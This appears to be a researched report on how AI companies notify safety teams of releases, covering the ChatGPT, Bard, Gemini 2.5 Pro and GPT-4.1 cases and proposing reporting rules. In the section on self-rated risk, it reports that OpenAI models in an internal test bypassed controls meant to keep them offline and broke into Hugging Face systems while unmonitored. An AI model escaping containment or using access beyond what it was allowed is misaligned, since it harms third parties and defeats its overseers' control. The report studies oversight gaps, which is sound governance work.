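# Keeping safety teams informed of release decisions in AI companies

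## Who decides on a release, and who is meant to hear of it

A release, or deployment, is when an AI company makes a model, a feature or a change available to users, who may be the general public, a partner firm's customers or the company's own employees. The larger AI companies also employ people to work out what harm a release could do and to reduce it. Their titles vary (alignment, preparedness, trust and safety, responsible AI), so this report calls all of them "safety teams". Safety teams can assess only the releases they know about, and they do not always hear about a release when their company ships something new most weeks.

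### From training to general release

Researchers first train a neural network on a very large body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months. They then fine-tune it, training it further on smaller sets of examples and ratings so that it behaves as the company wants. Research leaders run training, and executives decide how much computing power it gets. Next, the company's own staff start to use the model, for instance to write code. This step, called internal deployment, tends to be the least formal, since a research or engineering manager can often grant access without asking anyone else.

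Testing overlaps with internal use. The safety team measures the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and staff or outside specialists deliberately try to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming. A product team then gives access to some trusted customers, people on a waiting list or a small percentage of users, and watches what happens. For the general release, the product team finishes the interface and the announcement, lawyers check matters such as privacy and copyright, and a senior executive approves the release. The board of directors supervises the executives who make these decisions but rarely decides on individual releases itself. Some companies add a review body, such as the joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021.

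Many releases skip part of this sequence. A feature that runs on an existing model enters near the end, and the people who tested the model may not be involved.

Companies publish two kinds of document as part of the process. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A system card, or model card, comes out with a particular release and describes the model and the safety tests the company ran on it. OpenAI issued one in January 2025 for Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, even though the company called Operator a "research preview", as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Companies use that phrase for early or unfinished products,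 but it has no standard meaning across companies.

Both documents mostly cover models that the company itself considers new, so it can release a new interface for an older model without producing either document.

### Notice, consultation, approval and veto

Suppose a product team plans to switch on a feature next Thursday that lets its chatbot remember earlier conversations. If the product manager writes to tell the safety team about the plan, the safety team has had notice. Consultation means that the manager also asks what could go wrong and must consider the answer, but may launch regardless. If the safety team's approval is required, the feature stays off until the team agrees. If the head of safety has a veto, the launch goes ahead on Thursday unless the head of safety stops it.

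A feature that needs the safety team's approval can't be released until the team gives it, whereas a feature the team can veto goes ahead if the team says nothing. Failing to tell the holder of a veto about a release therefore has the same result as getting that person's consent.

Consultation also depends on notice, since nobody can give a view on a plan they have not heard of. Where the safety team's approval is required, a missing signature can block a launch even if nobody remembered to write to the team, but only if there is a release gate, a point that the release cannot pass until a person or software has checked for the signature. The product team must also have classed the change as one that needs a signature. If the manager thinks of the memory feature as a small change to the settings, no request goes out, and the safety team never learns that it had a decision to make.

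Notice alone is weak, of course. A safety team that hears of every launch and can influence none of them is only well informed.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the release a free "research preview" to gather users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions, and it expected its automatic content filter to miss some unsafe material.

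Willison quotes a February 2023 Forbes report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues had shelved ChatGPT the previous autumn in favour of more specialized tools, then reversed course in November. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, a stronger model already in development, or at least for something more polished. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had the deciding vote, pushed for an early release, as did Altman. Schulman made the final decision about two weeks before the end of November. The team had already tried the prototype on some 50 friends and family members. It cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to concentrate on red teaming, because nobody had yet tested the system's security weaknesses. The Verge's account mentions no formal sign-off by a safety team.

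Mark Chen, who later became OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that whether to launch at all was still "a real decision" the night before the launch. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, asked the model ten hard questions that night and liked perhaps five of the answers.

A fair number of people knew about the ChatGPT launch, but others did not. In the best-known account, published in The Atlantic in November 2023 and excerpted by Willison (2023), Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that the launch was so low-key that many employees who weren't directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realize it had happened. Some of those who did know started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The phrase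 "low-key research preview" became an office joke, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

Some of OpenAI's safety staff must have known about the launch, and Hao and Warzel did not claim otherwise. The acknowledgments in the launch post include Jan Leike, whom MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) identifies as the leader of the company's alignment team, and his work was part of the product. The people who were unaware of the launch worked on safety elsewhere in the company. It is unclear how many there were or whether any of them would normally have reviewed such a release. The Atlantic's article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. That is decent sourcing for a company of that size, but this detail still rests on one report.

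The betting story also comes in two versions. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, and colleagues called this wildly optimistic. The two versions may describe separate contests. In both, nearly everyone was wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### What the board knew

OpenAI's board had a stronger claim than most boards to be told about releases, because it governed a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity. Helen Toner, who was a director when ChatGPT was released, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board was not told beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024).

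Two years later, Toner repeated this under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he cofounded. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner first became aware of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. The two accounts differ but are compatible, and she was recalling events from more than three years earlier.

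A second director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release took place "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But her evidence on this point agrees with what Toner had said in public two years before.

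The board members who heard nothing were the outside directors, whose role was to check the insiders. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were also directors, but they worked at the company. Some directors can therefore know of a plan without anyone having informed the board as a whole.

### The case for the defence

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, disputed Toner's criticisms in The Economist in May 2024. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they cited a review which found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over the pace of development or over statements to investors and customers. That finding concerns the reasons for the dismissal and has no bearing on whether anyone told the directors about ChatGPT.

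Their other argument does bear on it. They wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. What is known about expectations inside OpenAI supports the description of ChatGPT as a research project. Brockman later said the team thought the real excitement would come with GPT-4, Business Insider reported. The betting pool is also good evidence that the low forecasts were sincere, because nobody was using them to impress the public. If a chief executive expects a demonstration to draw only a few tens of thousands of people, not telling the board about it is not obviously odd.

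The second half is true of the underlying model but less true of the product. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's programming interface since the spring. ChatGPT added further training on dialogue and a chat window that required no skill in writing prompts, and it was free to anyone who signed up. A test of what the model can do might well give the same result before and after these changes, but many more people, and different kinds of people, could now misuse it or believe its mistakes.

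Altman also seems to have told the board about release plans when he thought they mattered. On 1 October 2022, two months before the launch, he emailed the directors about releasing a language model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers, and promised further discussion at the next meeting. The email came out in the Musk lawsuit, and Willison published an extract. Altman probably didn't tell the board about the November launch because it seemed too minor to mention, though Toner concluded, more harshly, that he had no wish to help the board with its oversight.

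### Would notice have changed anything?

It is well established that the outside directors had no notice of the launch. Two of them have testified to it, and Taylor and Summers responded by arguing that the launch was modest. Some safety staff probably did not know either, though the evidence for this is thinner. Nobody has shown that telling either group would have changed the launch, and there are reasons to doubt it. A safety team told in mid-November would have heard the same forecast as everyone else and might reasonably have given a small research preview a light review. Red teaming was also already under way, and Schulman and Altman wanted to ship.

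Advance notice might have made more difference in the weeks after the launch, when the people who deal with misuse faced a million users instead of 50,000. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have shipped just before a holiday week if he had known how big the launch would be.

The weakness in the defence, as his remark suggests, is that the launch team decided how important the release was, and the people who might have questioned that judgment never heard about the release. Expecting few users is a reasonable ground for a short review, but a poor one for telling nobody, because then nobody else can challenge a wrong forecast.

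OpenAI's staff have since made a broader argument for releasing early. Chen said on the company's podcast that user feedback has become part of how OpenAI handles safety, and that there is no substitute for releasing models and reverting what goes wrong. The argument has some merit, since red teaming never finds everything. But someone has to watch for problems after a release, and a safety team cannot do that for a product it does not know is live. Turley added that OpenAI used to ship models like hardware, in rare launches that had to be right, and now ships them like software, with frequent updates. Launch teams therefore have far more occasions to decide that a change is too small to mention to the safety team.

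A company that wants to avoid a repeat has to answer these questions:

1. Does calling a release a preview, a demo or an experiment change who reviews it?
2. Which releases and changes must staff report to the safety team? In 2022 a new chat window on an existing model could pass for nothing new.
3. Can the notice go out without anyone having to remember to send it?
4. How long before the launch must it arrive? Schulman's final call left about two weeks, with a holiday in the middle.
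5. Who reviewed the release and who agreed to it, and where can a colleague look that up a year later?
6. Why do employees who know of a launch not mention it to the safety team? At OpenAI some knew enough to bet on it.
7. How can someone who thinks a launch is a mistake object in time, and who has to reply?
8. How would the company discover that its safety team is missing releases, other than by a chance question from an employee or a screenshot on Twitter?

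## How the name given to a release can take it out of review

A product team that calls its release a preview, a demo or an experiment may get a lighter review, or none. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule if the company bases its review requirements on the category of release and lets the people who want to ship choose the category.

### From category to review

Suppose a company requires a three-week safety review for every "new model" but only a one-page checklist for an "experiment". A product team wants to put a fine-tuned model online in ten days, and the product manager has to enter the type of release on the launch form. The manager could defend "new model", because nobody outside the company has used the model, or "experiment", because the team wants to see what people do with it. If the manager chooses "experiment", the team completes the checklist itself and, as with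 the chatbot's memory feature, the safety team never learns that the label was open to dispute.

The manager may be sincere. But choosing the heavier category makes the team miss its launch date, while any harm from wrongly choosing the lighter one comes later and falls on users. Over many releases, doubtful cases will therefore tend to end up in the lighter category and stay there. If the experiment proves popular and the company opens it to everyone, the process doesn't require the manager to fill in the box again.

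A team may put a release in the lighter category because of an honest forecast that turns out wrong, as OpenAI's did for ChatGPT. When the rule has two plausible meanings, the team may pick the one that lets it ship. Or it can knowingly mislabel the release to avoid the review.

A release may be misnamed because of a bad forecast, a convenient interpretation of the rules, or deliberate misdescription. The safety team may hear equally little in each case, but the remedies differ. A company can correct a bad forecast by checking it against the actual user numbers. Convenient interpretations become rarer if someone without a launch date to meet interprets the rules. Neither measure does much about a person who misdescribes a release on purpose. Outsiders can seldom tell the three cases apart, because they differ in what someone knew and wanted at the time.

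### Bard, the experiment

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after the launch of ChatGPT. The company's launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard "an early experiment". Google required users to sign up, admitted only those in the United States and Britain, and capped the number of exchanges in a conversation.

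Google's leaders had apparently settled on the word "experiments" some months earlier. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, describes how senior management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products as long as Google called the products "experiments". Also that December, Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, told the group that reviewed products against the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Products would still need a score of 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

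In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group assessed Bard and recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reposted by Communications Today. Gennai, however, told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

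She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged it appropriate to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" that had stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A later section covers keeping records of who approved what.

If Gennai described the rule correctly to the Times, calling Bard an "experiment" limited the reviewers to consultation. They could list the harms Bard might do but could not say that Google should hold it back. The two reviewers made a recommendation anyway, so they either did not know about this limit or did not accept it.

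The label may not have made the difference. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for its cloud business and projects in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. If so, the reviewers may have had no power to stop Bard under any name, and "experiment" may only have supplied a justification. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later reported a similar defence from Gennai, who said that Bard was a preview and that review steps for demos were not typical. An anonymous former employee flatly rejected this defence in the same article, and Google called that person's claims old and inaccurate. Outsiders can't settle the question without the text of the rule as it stood in March 2023.

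The reviewers had notice of the launch. They had assessed the product, and nearly 7,000 people had viewed an internal message begging Google not to launch it.

The senior leaders had approved a limited launch of Bard, and the limits were real, but Google had dropped most of them by 10 May, seven weeks after the launch. *What's ahead for Bard* (Hsiao, 2023), published that day, announced the end of the waiting list and access in more countries, and still called Bard "our experiment".

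### Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental and then a preview

On 25 March 2025 Google released a model as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". The company said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It cited Google's July 2023 promise at the White House to publish safety reports for all significant new public releases of models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was such a model by Google's description, and the passage Transformer quoted contains no exception for experimental releases.

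On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in an interview that TIME later summarized that the model had no model card yet because the release was experimental. In such a release, Google makes a model available in a limited way, uses feedback to improve it, and then publishes the card at the production launch. Doshi added that Google had already run its safety tests. But a few days before she spoke, the company had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, so the release no longer seems to have been limited.

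Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it began to offer the model as a "Preview". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, describes the preview as essentially the same model as the experimental one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports this. In the version dated 9 May, Google notes that it now uses the name "Experimental (03-25)" for the model it had previously identified as the "Preview", to distinguish it from a newer version. So the same system had no card until Google began calling it a preview.

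The first card had only a brief section on safety. According to TIME, Google replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page version containing the results of specific evaluations. The model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, and the model did not reach that level. The result was still serious enough for the company to begin a response plan with more frequent testing. The public had been using the model for over a month before they could read about the result.

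A model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a model card. The list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which runs into November 2026, has entries for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. The apparent reason, given in a footnote, is that Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit the year before. They asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Under that definition, a release would count as deployment whatever the company called it. The next section applies this approach to companies' internal rules. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that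 the model had gone through rigorous checks.

### What a missing document can show

Google's safety staff may have been fully informed about Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a spokesperson said the company had completed internal evaluations before the release, including "assurance evaluations" by people outside the development team. In the model card, Google adds that its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed those results and made the release decisions. If the March release went through that process, the council had to approve it rather than just be told about it.

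Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the late model card. He thought Google either had not finished its testing or had finished and was now holding back results until a model reached all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's statements fit the second explanation better, but outsiders had no way to check them.

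Google told TIME that it gave the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, access to the model only after its release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. The institute is an outside body, and Google did not say whether the experimental label was the reason for the delay.

Companies have also published safety documents late, or not at all, for releases without a modest label such as "preview". Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME found that it had still not published a safety report for the model in late August. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, in February 2025 and published its system card 22 days later. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, and it gave Transformer some information about the tests on request. Yet only a month before,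 OpenAI had issued a card for Operator, which it called a "research preview". The label alone evidently does not determine whether a release gets a timely safety document, even within one company.

A late or missing card is therefore weak evidence about internal review. Doshi's explanation is better evidence in the Gemini case, because it shows that a senior manager thought "experimental" was a good enough reason to give the press for publishing less about a model anyone could use. A product manager could give a colleague in safety the same reason, and would probably face fewer follow-up questions.

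### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI gave a different kind of reason in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI did not call GPT-4.1 a preview or an experiment, and promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o, the model many of its business customers were using.

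This was a reasonable reading of the rules. An OpenAI spokesperson referred the reporter of CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* to the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers a new deployment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's 2023 statement that it would prioritize models more powerful than the industry frontier. Very similar wording in Google's White House pledge clearly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but such wording does not cover GPT-4.1.

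Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on how its abilities compare with those of the best models available, but much everyday harm depends on how many people use a model and how well its safeguards hold. SplxAI, a firm that sells red teaming, built the same financial-advice chatbot on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1, with the same eleven security rules. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, it found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

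SplxAI makes money from concerns like these, and its testers got better results after spending four or five hours rewriting the chatbot's instructions as OpenAI recommends. But many businesses would have switched to the new model and kept their old instructions. A reviewer who asked only whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier would have had no reason to look into this.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them. That seems right, because staff who remember the commitment may otherwise go on believing that a review is taking place.

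### Is GPT-5.4 Pro a separate model?

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a slower, much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the strongest system available at the time for several kinds of risky work, including biological research. Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two had discovered the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card of its own either.

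Readers soon corrected them on an important point, and they amended the article. Pro is probably the Thinking model with software around it that makes several attempts at a problem and selects the best, rather than a separate model. Pro versions had also gone without their own cards since at least o3-pro. One commenter suggested that OpenAI probably reasoned that if the underlying model is safe to release even when a malicious user builds such software around it, then OpenAI's own version must be safe too.

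The argument is reasonable and may be correct, but it assumes that the tests on the underlying model allowed for the extra performance. OpenAI was more cautious in the GPT-5 system card. It wrote that running attempts in parallel can raise scores and that the model was close to the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, so it had also tested the Pro version on biology. It is unknown whether OpenAI privately did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and the co-author would bet that OpenAI did not test Pro as fully as Thinking, though they thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

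OpenAI classified the product differently for different purposes. Its price list for developers listed Pro as a separate model, but the system card listed only Thinking. A company could apply an internal rule just as inconsistently. If safety staff must be told about "new models", someone has to decide whether a new way of running an old model counts, and whoever fills in the launch form may decide differently from the marketing department.

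### An ignition switch and a flight-control system

In two older engineering cases, investigators could read the internal documents, so the effect of the category is much easier to trace.

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power assistance for steering and braking, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. His 2014 report describes how staff who received complaints about stalling from 2004 on treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience".

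Because GM had classified the switch problem as one of convenience, engineers could weigh it against the cost of a fix, whereas GM would have had to fix a safety defect at any cost. In 2005 the engineers closed an inquiry into the switch without changing it, partly because no proposed fix had an acceptable business case. GM did not begin its recall until February 2014, and it eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars. The company acknowledged 13 deaths when Valukas reported, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

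The engineers seem to have made an honest mistake, at least in the early years, rather than chosen the category to dodge a review. They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car, and did not understand that its airbags were off. Labeling the fault a convenience problem then made the mistake harder to discover, because convenience problems did not attract the people who would have asked about airbags. The parallel with AI releases is only partial, because GM was sorting complaints about a car already on the road, not deciding whether to release one.

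Boeing's case comes closer to deliberate relabelling. The company gave the 737 MAX a system named MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. A September 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reproduced notes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might make certification and pilot training more demanding. They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a function that earlier 737s already had. A Boeing employee whose role was to represent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed.

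Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The official who approved the request did not know that Boeing had redesigned the system to act at lower speeds and with more force. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

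The report, written by the committee's Democratic majority, listed the description of MCAS as only one of many failings. Another was that the system relied on a single sensor at a time, which was dangerous whatever it was called. The notes are valuable because they record the motive, and the AI cases have no such record. They also show that involving a reviewer isn't enough if the reviewer agrees to the more limited description and the product then changes.

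### Why companies should keep some light reviews

Abolishing the lighter category and giving every release a full review would be a mistake. Without small trials, the first test with real users would be the full launch. OpenAI's argument for releasing early applies to small trials too, since a few thousand strangers will try things that fifty colleagues do not. Hsiao and Collins gave a similar reason for opening Bard, saying that Google had learned a lot from its own testing and that the next step was to get feedback from more people.

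Reviewers' time is also limited. Suppose a safety team can complete two thorough reviews a month and the company wants to run twenty small trials. If every trial needs a thorough review, eighteen are still waiting after the first month. Either most of the trials never happen or the reviewers skim all twenty, and a trial that needed three weeks of review gets a day and a half. Product teams would also have a stronger reason to avoid the word "release". Requiring a published report on the first day of every trial could similarly leave safety staff writing up minor trials when they should be testing a major model.

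Caution had drawbacks at Google too. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers had trouble getting access to its most advanced models and tried out ideas on other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbot projects, saw some positive changes in the new urgency.

These are good arguments for a lighter review of small trials, but not for telling the safety team nothing, and they don't apply to a product that is called small but isn't.

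### When a release has earned the label

A company can tie the lighter review to limits that the safety team can check. The most obvious limit is a cap on the number of users, which software enforces through a waiting list or a quota. Bard had something like this for its first seven weeks. Google removed whatever limit Gemini 2.5 Pro had within days, while still describing the release as limited.

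An end date also matters, because without one a company can keep calling a product an "experiment" for as long as the label suits its marketing. If a trial closes after, say, six weeks unless someone gets approval to continue, the team has to come back and describe the product as it is by then. Bard's launch post set no end date and promised expansion to more countries and languages.

The company also has to be able to withdraw the product easily. It can switch off a chatbot on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall a model whose files people have downloaded. Withdrawal gets harder as customers build the product into their own services, or as an executive promises it to a large partner. Before the trial starts, the team should name the person who can end it and write down what would make that person do so.

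A cap on the number of users works best for harms that grow with that number, such as bad advice or offensive answers. It works poorly where a single user could do great damage. If a model can give substantial help with making a biological weapon, tests for dangerous capabilities have to come before even a small preview. For most other risks the cap can work, provided that a team approved for 5,000 users has to go through the full review before admitting more, whatever it calls the product.

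## Writing the rule for which releases and changes must be reported

A reporting rule is a company's written test for which releases and changes the safety team must hear about. The rule determines only whether the team is told. Once the team knows a release is coming, it can decide how closely to review it.

Staff need to be able to apply the rule quickly, and two product managers looking at the same release should reach the same answer. Words such as "major", "significant" and "high-risk" make that unlikely, because people with a launch date to meet tend to judge their own release minor. A rule leaves less room for interpretation if it relies on facts that a product manager knows, such as who will gain access through the release.

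### Five questions about a release

As an illustration, a company could require a notice whenever the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Will anyone be able to use the model or feature who could not use it before, including partners, testers and the company's own staff?
2. Has anyone changed how the model behaves or what it can do, for instance by training it further, rewriting its standing instructions or letting it spend more computation on each answer?
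3. Will the model reach tools or data that it could not reach before, such as a web browser, a customer's email or the company's source code?
4. Does the change remove, loosen or replace a safeguard, such as a content filter or a cap on users?
5. Would the company find it hard to withdraw the release completely within an hour?

The question about access applies even when the model hasn't changed. Google would have had to send a new notice when it dropped Bard's waiting list, because many more people could then use the chatbot. The question about tools and data matters because a model that goes wrong does more damage if it has access to someone's email account than if it can only write text.

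Two recent releases show why the rule needs a separate question about safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A test of the underlying model's abilities would give the same result for both, although they carry different risks. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic aimed to block the same risky exchanges but chose to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The change in version number from 5 to 5.1 doesn't indicate this. Anthropic described both releases in system cards, so its safety staff evidently knew about them, but a company whose rule was based only on model names or version numbers could easily miss such a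 change.

No list of questions will cover every kind of change engineers make, so the rule needs to tell teams to report when in doubt, and someone outside the product team must decide what the questions mean. Under OpenAI's main safety framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but it can only do so if someone brings the case to the group.

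### Three rules applied to the launch of ChatGPT

Three hypothetical reporting rules that OpenAI could have had in November 2022 illustrate how much the wording matters.

The rule "report every new model" gives different results depending on who reads it. A manager could honestly have described ChatGPT as an old model with a chat window, while a colleague could just as honestly have called it a new model because it had been trained further.

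The rule "report any release that we expect to draw more than 200,000 users in its first week" is clearer but fails. In The Atlantic's account of the office betting pool, the highest guess was 100,000, which was at least ten times too low, so nobody would have sent a notice. A lower threshold would have helped somewhat, but a rule that relies on forecasts will tend to miss products that turn out far more popular than anyone expected, and the safety team most needs to know about those.

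Staff can apply the rule "report any release that gives people access to a model they could not use before" without making a forecast. OpenAI's staff knew before they launched ChatGPT that anyone who signed up would be able to use it, so under this rule they would have had to report the launch.

Forecasts are still useful after the notice arrives for deciding which release to review first and how many people should be on call afterwards.

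### When the company rates its own risk

A company could also let the product team rate the risk of its own releases and report only those it rates above "low". This is circular, because the product team needs the safety team's help to get the rating right, but asks for that help only after rating a release above "low".

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese newspaper report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered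 riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has since adopted rules that leave less to judgment. In August it made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). An engineer can look up whether a model has tools, but its capability has to be estimated, and OpenAI's estimate in July was wrong. The same reasoning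 applies to rules about which releases and changes must be reported.

### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks are the nearest thing to published reporting rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists timelines for evaluations as a shared element, whether the evaluations happen before deployment, during training or after deployment. But the frameworks cover only the gravest harms. OpenAI limits its main framework to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A safety team also has to deal with many lesser harms, so its reporting rule has to be broader.

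OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new releases and to updates alike, if the model could plausibly cross one of the framework's capability thresholds and OpenAI's safeguards do not yet deal with the risks that come with it. This is the test OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1. The framework's examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. Another example is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, such as adding significant new features, letting customers fine-tune the model, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly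 significant increases in capability".

That is a good list, and calling an update a "preview" would not take it out of scope. Its weakness is how it treats variants. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the "High" threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This is a sensible rule for safeguards but would work badly for notice, because finding an unexpected increase requires measuring the variant, and the safety team cannot do that if it does not know the variant exists.

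The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still using it in September, when it classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

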